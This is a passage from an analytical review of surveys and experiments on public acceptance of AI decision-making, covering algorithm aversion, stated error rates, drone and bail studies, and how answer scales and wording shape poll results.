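In the first experiment, the adviser was either another online worker or an AI with an impressive name, "Galaxy II" or "Supernova ZETA". Both had supposedly scored higher than most participants in an earlier experiment. The AI had more influence on average (0.57) than the worker (0.45), which is called algorithm appreciation. In the second experiment, the human adviser was a group of experts, and the algorithm combined the answers of several online workers. This time the experts had more influence (0.58) than the algorithm (0.45), which is called algorithm aversion.

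These two experiments changed both descriptions at once. In a third, Hou and Jung compared six descriptions, and each participant saw one human and one machine:

| Adviser | Description | Average influence |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Had years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI | Scored higher than most participants | 0.61 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | Combined the answers of several online workers | 0.51 |
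| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Online worker | Scored higher than most participants | 0.41 |

Scores differed by up to 0.28 among the three humans but by only 0.10 among the three machines. A researcher would find aversion by comparing the experts with the algorithm, but appreciation by comparing the online worker with the AI. On average across the descriptions, the humans scored 0.52 and the machines 0.56, not a significant difference. Participants also rated how knowledgeable each adviser was, and in the first two experiments these ratings fully accounted for the differences in influence. But participants gave the ratings after deciding how far to follow the advice, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their decisions.

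The samples are a weakness because Hou and Jung's preset rules for discarding careless answers removed about two-thirds of the participants, leaving 47, 36 and 129 people in the three experiments. In the third, only the differences between the experts and the other two humans remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that the description of the human matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular comparison between a human and a machine. The task was also limited to taking advice on a trivial question, and participants always made the final decision.

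### How much of the conflict comes from the comparator

The two groups of studies differ in the type of decision as well as in how they describe the human. Physicians appear in studies of medical decisions, where people may want a human for other reasons, while fellow participants mostly appear in studies of guessing and estimation. The pattern also has exceptions. In Hou and Jung's own list, one study found aversion when the alternative was just "a human driver", and another found appreciation when it was just "a human".

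*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), the largest attempt to settle the conflict, attributes it to differences between tasks. The meta-analysis, published in the journal *Psychological Bulletin*, combines 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and see no need to tailor the decision to the individual. MIT Sloan, the business school, gives predicting a product's sales and estimating a painting's age as examples. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.27), but elsewhere they preferred humans by an average of 0.50 (d = −0.50). The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.

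Effects vary widely around these averages. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports that, with eight outliers removed, 80% of new studies of the tasks most favourable to AI should find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still find aversion. The other features that the meta-analysis tested, as listed in the supplement, include study quality and whether the AI was a physical robot, but not whether the human was an expert or a layperson. The comparator could therefore account for some of the remaining variation.

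Hou and Jung's third experiment gives a rough idea of how much the choice of human comparator could matter. The experts and the online worker differed in influence by 0.28, or about 0.9 standard deviations. In the meta-analysis, the average for tasks where people prefer humans and the average for tasks where they prefer AI differ by 0.77. Changing the human can therefore have as large an effect as changing the type of task. But this estimate comes from a small experiment on trivial questions and from the two human descriptions that were furthest apart. The comparator probably explains a substantial part of the conflict between the two literatures, though nobody yet knows how much. To find out, researchers would have to vary the human and the task independently in the same experiment.

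The meta-analysis compared studies in which each participant judged both the human and the AI with studies in which each participant judged only one. Appreciation was stronger when participants judged only one. This fits the small difference between Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's groups, and suggests that a side-by-side comparison tends to make people judge the AI less favorably. However, the two sets of studies may also have differed in other ways, and some that asked about both may have shown them one after the other rather than side by side.

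A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), describes consumers' resistance to AI as "often an artifact of how researchers study it". It covers 440 results from 76,142 participants and finds an average effect of −0.21, though the effect has shrunk almost to zero in the most recent years. The two meta-analyses differ on robots. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, while *Not all AI is created equal* found that robots got the most negative responses.

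The shrinking aversion may be consistent with the survey described earlier, in which acceptance of AI fell after chatbots spread. Someone can come to think an AI performs as well as a human and still become more opposed to its use.

### Questions that name no alternative

Leaving out the alternative, which a pollster may do to avoid steering respondents, is neutral only if respondents don't fill it in themselves. The Brookings experiment suggests that they fill in at least some of what is missing. Respondents split about evenly when told that the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, but 65% chose the human when given no information about accuracy. Many apparently assumed that the human would make fewer mistakes, or at least preferred not to take a chance on the algorithm. When the survey gave a high error rate for the algorithm and omitted the human's, only 26% chose the algorithm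 at equal prices, although the human could have made just as many mistakes.

A second experiment by Caro-Burnett and Kaneko also left a detail for participants to fill in. All 563 participants rated only AI drivers, but some first read that "the government" had allowed autonomous cars to make ethical decisions, or voted in a fictional referendum that always approved them. The text did not say which country's government. The referendum raised ratings by 0.28 stars in Japan and the United States and lowered them by 0.22 in Bolivia and India. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko attribute this to people's trust in their own institutions. Their explanation is plausible but not firmly established, because the experiment covered only four countries and used students in two of them and paid online workers in the other two.

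None of these experiments asked people what alternative they had imagined when the question did not name one. Some may have imagined a careful official, and others an official who had treated them badly. Others may have imagined no alternative and considered only whether the system could make a serious mistake, which any human official could also make. If 40% of respondents say they would accept an AI system for benefit claims, that figure combines these judgments in unknown proportions.

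Bambauer and Risch argue that an algorithm should be compared with the human who would really decide in its place, not an ideal one. A survey for the welfare office could therefore state how long its officials take and how often appeals overturn their decisions. Even then, the wording would not be perfectly neutral. Hou and Jung told participants that both the AI and the online worker had "scored higher than most" in an earlier experiment, yet the AI influenced them much more. A pollster who cannot find a neutral description can still randomly assign each respondent one of two or three realistic alternatives and publish the result for each.

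## What respondents are told about accuracy and error

Even when a survey names a realistic alternative to an AI system, respondents may not know how often either one makes mistakes. Stated accuracy is the information the question gives them about those error rates. Kreps and colleagues gave a precision figure in every profile, so their experiment could show that people prefer 99% to 85%, but not what people assume when they see no figure. An experiment on autonomous weapons directly compared giving a figure with giving none.

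### A choice between two drones

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023) reports a June 2022 survey that asked 999 Americans about an imaginary military operation in Nigeria. A task force with a United Nations mandate had learned of a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a village. Its commander could attack with a remote-controlled drone, whose targets a human pilot would choose, or an autonomous drone, whose targets a computer program would choose. All respondents read that either drone might kill civilians mistaken for insurgents. They then said which drone the commander should use.

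The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five versions. The control version gave no further information about the risk of hitting civilians. The other four cited data from previous operations. In two of them, the risk was equal for both drones, and one of those two added that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. In the last two, the risk was higher for the remote-controlled drone, modestly in one and much higher in the other.

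In the control group, 7% chose the autonomous drone, so the odds were 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075. Rosendorf and colleagues report an odds ratio of 2.011 between the equal-risk group and the control group. This raises the odds to about 0.151, which corresponds to a share of 0.151/1.151, or 13%. The odds ratio between a modest advantage and equal risk was 10.24, which implies 61%, and the ratio between a large and a modest advantage was 1.241, which implies 66%. These shares are slightly too low because 7% is a rounded figure. Only one set of whole numbers fits both the group sizes and the odds ratios:

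| Risk of hitting civilians | People in the group | Chose the autonomous drone | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 216 | 16 | 7% |
| Equal | 202 | 28 | 14% |
| Equal, with accountable officers | 189 | 31 | 16% |
| Modestly lower for the autonomous drone | 188 | 117 | 62% |
| Much lower for the autonomous drone | 204 | 137 | 67% |

Nearly all of the change came when the autonomous drone went from being as risky as the other drone to being slightly safer. Making it much safer added about 5 points, which could be due to chance. The rise from 7% to 14% is also uncertain, because it was no longer significant when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the American population, or when they left out people who could not recall the stated risk.

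The form of the question may have contributed to the jump. Respondents saw the two risks together, so even a slightly lower chance of killing civilians gave them an easy reason to prefer one drone. Choosing a drone also didn't require approving of it, because respondents who first answered "neither" still had to pick one. The 62% may therefore include people who opposed the attack altogether.

### What people assume when they see no figures

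To find out what the control group might have been assuming, Rosendorf and colleagues gave the same text to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. On average, they put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. A question that gives no error rates is not neutral about them, because most of the control group probably assumed that both drones were dangerous and that the autonomous one was more so.

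People were also more likely to choose the autonomous drone when their estimates favoured it, with the odds multiplied by 1.036 for each percentage point in its favour. Removing an 18-point disadvantage should therefore multiply the odds by 1.036^18, or about 1.9. Telling people that the risks were equal had a similar effect, with an odds ratio of 2.011, so mistaken guesses could account for all of that small increase.

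Respondents' guesses about the risks cannot account for the jump to 62%. At the same rate, the difference between the risks would have to change by about 66 percentage points to multiply the odds by 10.24, far more than a "modest" advantage. A stated difference seems to affect people much more than one they have guessed. They may have little confidence in their guesses, or the question may make them think they are supposed to judge risk.

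Most people in the control group who chose the remote-controlled drone said they did so because they were worried about mistakes, for example that a program could not tell civilians from fighters. But some wrote that a human should make any decision to kill, and in the sample of 300, people who thought the risks were about equal still tended to choose the remote-controlled drone.

Accountability had less influence than one might expect. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% said it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by the autonomous drone. They were no less likely than others to choose it, which fits the small difference between 14% and 16% in the main experiment. For human dignity, 71% saw no difference between being killed by one drone or the other. People who scored higher on a scale of concern for dignity chose the autonomous drone less often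 overall, but the difference was not significant in the groups where that drone was safer.

*Mind over Metal*, published in February 2026 by the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann, reports a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the stated risk and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. The effect of stating the risk is therefore not limited to Americans or to attacks on terrorists. Support was higher in China than in the other three countries.

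### The errors people expect and the errors they accept

People may expect a system to make more or fewer mistakes than they would accept. In *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany how many mistakes they expected and how many they would accept. For one question, respondents imagined 100 insolvent people and estimated how many of them Schufa, the German credit agency, would mistakenly rate as solvent. They then gave the highest number of such mistakes they would accept. Other questions covered the opposite mistake, as well as predictions of whether offenders would commit another crime, whether job applicants were suitable and whether people lived healthily.

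On average, people expected error rates of about 20% to 30% and would accept only 5% to 7%. The gap was 14 to 21 percentage points for every kind of decision and every kind of mistake.

Rebitschek and colleagues compared respondents' error estimates with the accuracy of two real systems, Schufa's credit score and COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve. This is the chance that a program gives a higher risk score to a random person who goes on to default or reoffend than to a random person who does not. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect program 1. They converted each respondent's two estimated error rates to this scale with a simplified method that, in effect, subtracts their average from 1. Someone who estimated both error rates at 20% would get a score of 0.80.

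| System | Actual score | Average score implied by estimates | Thought it more accurate than it is | Thought it less accurate than it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schufa | 0.81 | 0.80 | 45.5% | 33.0% |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.75 | 61.0% | 24.9% |

The study's title is right about COMPAS but overstates the result for Schufa's credit scoring. If the accuracy figure Schufa reports is correct, fewer than half of the respondents overestimated it, and the average estimate was almost exactly right. The same conversion gives average error rates of about 19% for Schufa and 32% for COMPAS, both several times what people said they would accept.

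People appear to hold algorithms and humans to similar standards. For the three decisions other than credit scoring, Rebitschek and colleagues randomly asked half of the respondents about computer programs and half about human experts. They found no overall difference in the errors people expected. People expected programs to overlook about 5 fewer suitable job applicants in 100 than personnel managers would, and to be slightly worse than humans at judging whether someone lived healthily. In some cases they would accept slightly fewer errors from a program, but people under 30 were more lenient towards programs than towards humans.

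The Americans in the drone survey, by contrast, expected far more mistakes from the program. Weapons may prompt more distrust than job applications do. The Americans also estimated both risks, while each German considered only a program or only an expert, so only the Americans had to judge which was worse.

The low limits of 5% to 7% are also weak evidence of what people would choose in practice. Respondents gave up nothing by naming a low number, and the questions did not include the alternative's error rate. If a pollster says that a benefits system gets 15% of claims wrong, many people will probably find this unacceptable, but some of them might still choose the system after learning that officials get 20% wrong.

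### Which errors the question counts

A system can make more than one kind of mistake, so a pollster must choose which error rate to state. The false positive rate is the share of people who were flagged, jailed or refused among those who should not have been. It can be very different from the share of flags that are wrong, as the German results on credit scoring show.

About 21 in 1,000 people in Germany default within a year. The average answers in the survey would allow a credit system to miss one of these 21 and to wrongly flag 58 of the other 979, a false positive rate of about 6%. The system would flag 78 people in total, and 58 of them, or 74%, would have repaid their debts. A pollster could say that the system wrongly flags 6% of people who repay, or that about three-quarters of the people it flags would have repaid. For someone who also knows how common defaults are, these are equivalence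 frames, like an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. Most respondents would not know the default rate, and the second version would probably get much less support.

The respondents may not have realised what they were accepting. Rebitschek and colleagues also used each person's answers to calculate the share of flags that would be correct, and these shares averaged 63%. The same calculation using the average accepted error rates gives only 26%. The first figure is higher because anyone who would accept no false alarms counts as requiring 100% of flags to be correct, which raises the average.

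Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, studied how people weigh different errors against each other. About 9,000 Americans took part in their conjoint experiment, and each considered either bail or bank loans. In the bail version, a judge or an algorithm decided which defendants to hold in jail before trial. Respondents saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose one from each pair. Every profile gave three figures, which varied at random:

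- the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after the decision-maker mistakenly released them
- the false positive rate for white defendants, meaning the percentage of those who were low-risk but stayed in jail
- the same rate for minority defendants

For loans, the figures were the default rate and the percentages of low-risk white and minority applicants who were refused. The text also explained that a difference between the two false positive rates raised concerns about racial discrimination. The table gives the change in the probability of being chosen when each figure rises by one percentage point:

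| Figure | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −0.011 | −0.043 |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.006 | −0.026 |
| False positive rate, minorities | −0.008 | −0.036 |
| Difference between the false positive rates | −0.002 | −0.008 |

The effects for loans look larger partly because the figures ranged only from 0% to 10%, compared with 10% to 50% for bail.

These numbers can be used to compare the value people placed on equality between groups with the value they placed on lower error rates. If a judge wrongly jails 40% of low-risk minority defendants and 20% of low-risk white defendants, the 20-point gap itself, apart from the effects of the two rates, lowers the judge's probability of being chosen by 20 × 0.002, or 0.04. Cutting both rates by 3 points would raise that probability by 3 × (0.006 + 0.008), or 0.042. People therefore valued closing the gap for its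 own sake about as much as a 3-point cut in both rates, though 0.002 is a rounded figure and the true equivalent could be anywhere from about 2 to 3.6 points. Moving both rates to 30% would raise the probability somewhat more, by about 0.06, because people gave more weight to the 10-point fall for minority defendants than to the 10-point rise for white ones.

When Bansak and Paulson asked people directly about their priorities for bail, the order was different. Equal false positive rates were the top priority for 26% of people, and low false positive rates for 20%. People may have felt they ought to say they cared about fairness, or they may support it in principle but give it less weight when it means giving up something else. The profiles also left respondents to work out the racial gap by subtraction, which some may not have bothered to do. However, the gap mattered no more to people who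 spent longer on the survey or had a college degree.

Bansak and Paulson conclude that the public cares most about the crime or default rate, but that result depends partly on how they divided the errors. Respondents saw one crime rate and two false positive rates. For bail, cutting both false positive rates by a point had a combined effect of 0.014, compared with 0.011 for cutting the crime rate by a point. The combined effect was also larger for loans. If the profiles had given a single rate of wrongful jailing, it might have been the most important figure. Bansak and Paulson point out that the label "crime rate" may have made that figure seem more important. "False positive rate" is a technical term, and "innocent people jailed" would probably have had a stronger effect.

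People also disagree with researchers about what counts as an error. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 Americans about automated decisions on health insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. The researchers treated accuracy, bias and resistance to manipulation as separate properties. One hiring question, for example, offered a choice between a system that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct and one that favoured nobody but was often wrong. But in their explanations, participants described biased or manipulated results as inaccurate. Someone with this view may take "95% accurate" to mean that a system is also fair.

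### What people want when accuracy is equal

Bansak and Paulson found that people preferred human decision-makers to algorithms even when neither was more accurate on average. They showed some respondents pairs that each contained a human and an algorithm, with error rates drawn from the same range for both. These respondents chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail (about 54% to 46%) and 4.3 for loans (about 52% to 48%). This suggests that people don't object to AI decisions only because they expect more mistakes.

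These averages combine people with opposite preferences. For bail, Republicans chose the human 12.7 points more often than the algorithm, and Democrats 4.5 points more often. People who were pessimistic about AI also preferred the human more strongly. Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm's decisions would need to result in a crime rate about 8 points lower than a human's for the two to be chosen equally often, but that no reduction in the racial gap would be enough.

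The preference for a human was far stronger in the drone experiment, where only 14% chose the autonomous drone at equal risk, than in the experiment by Bambauer and Risch, where about half chose the algorithm when it was as accurate as the human. The studies differ in many ways, including the default and the other information they gave, but people seem to object much more to a machine that decides whom to kill than to one that decides on loans or gift cards.

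In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) looked more closely at what people want besides accuracy. In their conjoint experiment, 1,919 American job seekers compared pairs of hiring systems and chose which they would rather be evaluated by. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. Independently of this error rate, the researchers varied who made the decision and what applicants could do about it.

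| Change to the system | Increase in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI involved | 0.272 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to review the decision | 0.156 |
| Applicants can choose a human evaluation from the start | 0.129 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent auditors check for bias | 0.068 |

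Respondents valued human involvement about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Kreps and colleagues had found that precision mattered three times as much as autonomy, but they tested different precision levels and did not ask people to imagine the system judging them.

The right to a review gives a clearer test of whether people care only about errors. If a system wrongly rejects 30 qualified applicants in 100 instead of 10, a review can help three times as many of them. People who value reviews only for correcting mistakes should therefore value them more when the error rate is higher. Wang and colleagues found no such increase, and they could rule out a change of more than 0.03 in the value of a review across the whole range of error rates. The bias audit and the option to choose a human from the start did not rise in value either. They also found no evidence that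 the value of human involvement rose, though they could not rule out a larger change there.

Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value these rights partly for their own sake. But the survey gave no information on how often a review would reverse a wrong decision. Applicants may also assume that a company with a careless system would be careless with reviews too. And people making eight quick choices may count the good features in each profile without working out how one affects the value of another.

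People may also care how an AI reaches its decisions, even when accuracy is equal. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, described three types of AI to 150 Americans. The first could not explain its decisions, the second explained reasoning that might feel foreign to humans, and the third explained reasoning that resembled a thoughtful person's. 86.6% could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the third if all three were equally accurate. A majority chose it in 5 of 16 areas, including bail, medical allocation and military targeting. People who cared only about results would have had no reason to prefer any of the three.

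The 86.6% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because respondents needed to imagine only one situation to say yes. The description may also have influenced the choices, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are more flattering than "foreign". Keswani and colleagues could have tested how much this mattered by giving some people a version that called the unfamiliar reasoning "rigorous" and the human-like reasoning merely "familiar".

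### Whether respondents believe the figures

A pollster who states an error rate asks people to set aside their own beliefs and answer as if the figure were true. Some will not or cannot do this. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 92% of participants correctly answered that the error rate had varied between the systems. This shows that they had noticed the figures, but they may still have doubted them.

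An experiment on lie detection suggests that beliefs about AI's ability are hard to change. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) compared a condition where the AI was highly accurate with one where it was not. People in the low-accuracy condition believed more strongly that AI was worse than the average person at detecting lies, but the difference was only about 0.3 standard deviations. Someone already convinced that machines cannot detect lies may treat an accurate AI as a lucky exception.

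Bansak and Paulson's results suggest the same thing. After respondents had made their ten choices, the researchers told them that the profiles were hypothetical and asked whether humans or algorithms perform better in the real world. For bail, about 40% said that judges are both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime low, and this group had chosen the human in 63% of the pairs. About a third said that algorithms are better in both respects, and they had chosen the algorithm in 56% of the pairs. This difference suggests that some respondents didn't accept the stated figures or cared about something other than performance.

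This pattern has other possible explanations. People who prefer human judges for some other reason may also think those judges perform well, and some may have adjusted their answers about the real world to fit the choices they had just made. Respondents who seem to object in principle to a good algorithm may instead doubt that it is as good as the survey says. The same may be true of the third of respondents who rejected the autonomous drone even when it was much safer. Researchers could distinguish an objection in principle from doubt about accuracy by asking people, after they choose, how many mistakes they actually expect each option to make.

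### Described systems and real ones

Rosendorf and colleagues found that most Americans would choose an autonomous drone over a remote-controlled one if they had to use one of the two and read in a survey that the autonomous drone was slightly safer. This does not establish their broader claim that if autonomous weapons eventually become better than human-operated ones at telling targets from civilians, "the public will support them." Outside a survey, people would not be given the risk as a settled fact. The evidence would come from armed forces and manufacturers with an interest in the result, critics would dispute it, and voters could reject both drones. Rosendorf and colleagues also acknowledge that the technology may never become that good.

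The 7% in the control group depends just as much on what respondents assume about accuracy. People who imagine a drone that picks the wrong target more than half the time have not said what they think of a reliable one. This matters because advocates of a ban on autonomous weapons cite public opposition as an argument for it. Some of these respondents would oppose a reliable drone too, just as some people refuse to let AI make certain decisions even when asked to assume it is more accurate than humans.

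The same distinction matters for less dramatic uses of AI, such as deciding benefit claims. If 60% of people would accept a system that decides 95% of claims correctly, a welfare office cannot claim their support for a system that decides 88% correctly. Even if the real system reaches 95%, that figure may be an average over many simple claims and a few difficult ones that it often gets wrong. The office could randomly vary the accuracy stated in its survey over a wide range, as Bansak and Paulson did with error rates, and later look up the support at the accuracy that independent tests find.

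Naming an existing system does not solve the problem, because people may misjudge how well it works. In the German survey, 61% thought COMPAS was more accurate than it is. If respondents had been asked whether courts should use it, many of those who said yes would have been approving a better program than the real one.

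## The answers offered and the degree of human control

A judge who uses COMPAS sees the program's score and then makes the decision. Someone may approve of this and still object to a program that sends people to jail without a judge. Neither answer to a yes-or-no question about whether courts should let AI decide fits this person well. Many researchers therefore offer a scale of answers, from a human deciding alone, through AI advice and human approval, to AI deciding alone. A scale captures more of what people think, but whoever reports the result must still choose which answers to combine.

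### One set of opinions, several majorities

Suppose a pollster asks 100 people how a welfare office should decide benefit claims, and they give these (invented) answers:

| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Officials decide, without AI | 30 |
| Officials decide, with advice from AI | 35 |
| AI decides, and an official checks each decision | 25 |
| AI decides alone | 10 |

A company that sells such systems could add the last three rows and report that 70% want the office to use AI. A trade union could add the first three and report that 90% are against autonomous AI. Both sums are correct, and both majorities include the 60 people in the middle rows. A newspaper could report that these 60 want humans and AI to work together, although they disagree about which should decide.

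Leaving out an answer changes the result too. Without the top row, the 30 people who want no AI would have to skip the question or pick another answer. If they all moved down one row, 65% would seem to favour AI advice and nobody would seem to reject AI altogether. If the pollster asked only the yes-or-no question "Should AI decide benefit claims?", the 10 people in the bottom row would say yes and the 65 in the top two would say no. The remaining 25 could give either answer, so support could be anywhere from 10% to 35%.

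A real poll shows the same overlap. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whose reading of medical scans they would prefer to rely on if AI had proved more accurate than humans. In response, 81% chose a combination of AI and a human, 14% chose a human alone, and 3% chose AI alone. So 84% wanted AI involved, and 95% wanted a human involved.

Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, saw this as a sign that people lack trust in AI. That may be part of the reason, but people who chose the combination did not have to give anything up, such as time or money. They may also have reasonably thought that a doctor could catch some of the mistakes even a more accurate program makes.

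### Yes, no and "not sure"

A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, asked 197 people whether developers should build various AI systems, such as one that determines who is eligible for government programmes. Participants answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a yes as 1 and a no as −1, then multiplied by confidence for a score from −5 to 5. If six people say yes with a confidence of 1 and four say no with a confidence of 5, then 60% are in favour, but the average score is (6 − 20)/10, or −1.4.

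Participants also wrote down what would make them change their answer. This helps in interpreting a no, which may mean "not until someone has tested it" or "never". An option such as "only a human should decide" doesn't separate these two meanings either. A pollster who wants to know how many people object in principle could offer both "not yet" and "never".

People with no settled view also need an answer they can choose. In June 2025, Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans about the control they had over how AI was used in their lives. 61% wanted more control, 17% were comfortable with what they had and 21% were not sure. If Pew had excluded the respondents who were not sure, it could have reported that 78% wanted more control (61/78).

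Pollsters do not treat "not sure" consistently, even within one questionnaire. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), online respondents could choose "not sure" when asked about AI's effect on society, but not when asked how confident they were in using chatbots. Phone respondents could answer "don't know" to the chatbot question, but interviewers were told not to read that option aloud. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, but only about 1% were unsure whether the government had regulated it too little or too much. The way the survey presented the options may explain some of this difference, since few people who can't say who should regulate AI are likely to have a firm view on how much the government has regulated it.

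### The same people asked in two ways

The researchers behind *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* put both an acceptance question and a scale of human control to the same people. They surveyed 1,514 adults in Switzerland in early 2022 and another 1,488 in the summer of 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. After reading a short definition of AI, respondents considered seven decisions:

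- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting someone's premium for liability insurance
- granting a loan
- diagnosing a patient
- choosing an applicant for a job interview
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each, the researchers asked how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". They also asked for the "optimal way" to make the decision. The table gives the average percentages across all seven:

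| Question | Answer | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Not acceptable at all | 23.9 | 30.1 | +6.2 |
| | Rather not acceptable | 23.4 | 22.0 | −1.4 |
| | Neutral | 15.1 | 15.7 | +0.6 |
| | Rather acceptable | 22.7 | 21.1 | −1.6 |
| | Definitely acceptable | 13.1 | 10.5 | −2.6 |
| | Don't know | 1.9 | 0.7 | −1.2 |
| Control | Human only | 18.0 | 25.5 | +7.5 |
| | Human decides with AI advice | 42.1 | 40.6 | −1.5 |
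| | AI decides, human checks | 30.0 | 26.1 | −3.9 |
| | AI only | 7.9 | 6.7 | −1.2 |
| | Don't know | 2.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 |

On both questions, opinion moved away from AI, and the largest change was in the answer most opposed to it. The demand for human control rose significantly for five of the seven decisions. Acceptance fell significantly for four or five of them (the article gives both numbers). The survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened in those 17 months.

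The two questions give very different impressions of how much people oppose AI. In 2023, 52% called an AI decision unacceptable and 32% called it acceptable, but 73% of answers to the control question gave AI some role. Someone who wants a doctor to make the diagnosis with advice from AI can consistently call an AI decision unacceptable and still give AI a role.

The totals also suggest what people meant by "acceptable". In 2023, 31.5% of answers called an AI decision acceptable, and 32.7% chose one of the two options in which AI decides. In 2022 the figures were 35.8% and 37.9%. If mostly the same people gave both answers, about four-fifths of those who accepted an AI decision in 2023 wanted a human to check it (26.1% out of 32.7%). The averages cannot confirm this overlap, but the researchers could check it by comparing each person's two answers.

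In its main analysis, the paper merges the two middle options into "human-AI collaboration", which fell from 72% to 67%. It calls the options "conceptually very similar", but in one a human makes the decision and in the other AI does. The paper also reports that most of the fall was in the option where AI decides, which the merged figure doesn't show.

Mixing the two formats can also exaggerate a contrast. The article reports that about 3% find AI without human oversight acceptable for ending therapy, while around 40% find AI "entirely acceptable" for detecting fake news. The first figure seems to come from the control question and the second from the acceptance question. People are probably more willing to let AI detect fake news, but these two figures can't be used to measure how much more.

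The choice between an average and a percentage affects how large a change looks. Among French speakers, average acceptance of an AI decision to end therapy fell from 2.11 to 1.68 on the five-point scale, while the share who wanted only a human to decide rose from 30% to 56%. German speakers' answers changed much less on both measures.

### What American polls asked in 2026

Two of the main American polling projects did not directly ask in 2026 whether AI should make decisions by itself. The questions that Pew published from its February survey of 5,119 adults cover chatbots, regulation and AI's effects on society. The closest is one that Pew Research Center (2026) published separately: "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" The answers were:

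| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely comfortable | 3% |
| Very comfortable | 4% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 16% |
| Not too comfortable | 28% |
| Not at all comfortable | 43% |

The other 6% were not sure or did not answer. The share who accept a driverless car is 23% if "somewhat comfortable" counts as acceptance and 7% if it doesn't. Pew Research Center avoids this choice in its summary by reporting the "somewhat comfortable" group separately. Only 5% of respondents had ever ridden in a driverless car, and those who had were more comfortable with the idea.

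Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and most took part both times. Its closest question was about AI's effect on the effectiveness of government services over the next ten years. In the spring, 24% expected a positive effect, 31% a negative one and 28% an equal mix, while 17% were not sure. These answers are weak evidence of who people think should decide benefit claims, because someone may expect AI to speed up the paperwork and still want an official to make every decision. In the summer, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but they could have had many things in mind besides autonomous decisions.

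Two other polls did include questions about AI deciding without a human, and their results differed. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026. Fewer than 10% would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or faster access to a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45% to 54% said AI should have no part in it. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final decision was 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

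In June 2026, YouGov asked 1,126 adult citizens whether they would let AI do various things "without any human review or oversight". Respondents could choose definitely would, probably would, probably would not or definitely would not. YouGov found that 25% would let AI decide whether they got a mortgage or loan, at least two and a half times the share in the Rutgers survey.

The answers offered could explain part of the gap. In the Rutgers survey, people who were fairly favourable to AI could choose to let it assist. YouGov's respondents could only say whether they would let AI decide alone, though they could give a cautious yes by answering "probably". But the gap could also arise because YouGov asked about people's own loans, or because the two surveys used different samples. A split-ballot experiment with the two formats could show how much the answers mattered.

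### Wanting AI to do the work and wanting it to lead

So far, the decisions have mostly been ones that institutions make about people. An AI agent, a program that can plan and carry out tasks with several steps, can also act for the person who uses it. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults about such agents between April and July 2026. Each person considered nine tasks, one from each area of life, drawn at random from a list of 45. They said how much of the task they would want AI to do if it "could do this task for you completely". The averages run from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task):

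| Area | Average |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health | 1.51 |

Across all areas, 41% of answers were "a lot" or "the entire amount", and 16% were "none". The averages do not show some of the disagreement. Personal finance is in the middle of the table, but 17% of answers favored handing over the entire task and 19% favored handing over none of it. For mental health, 32% of answers were "none".

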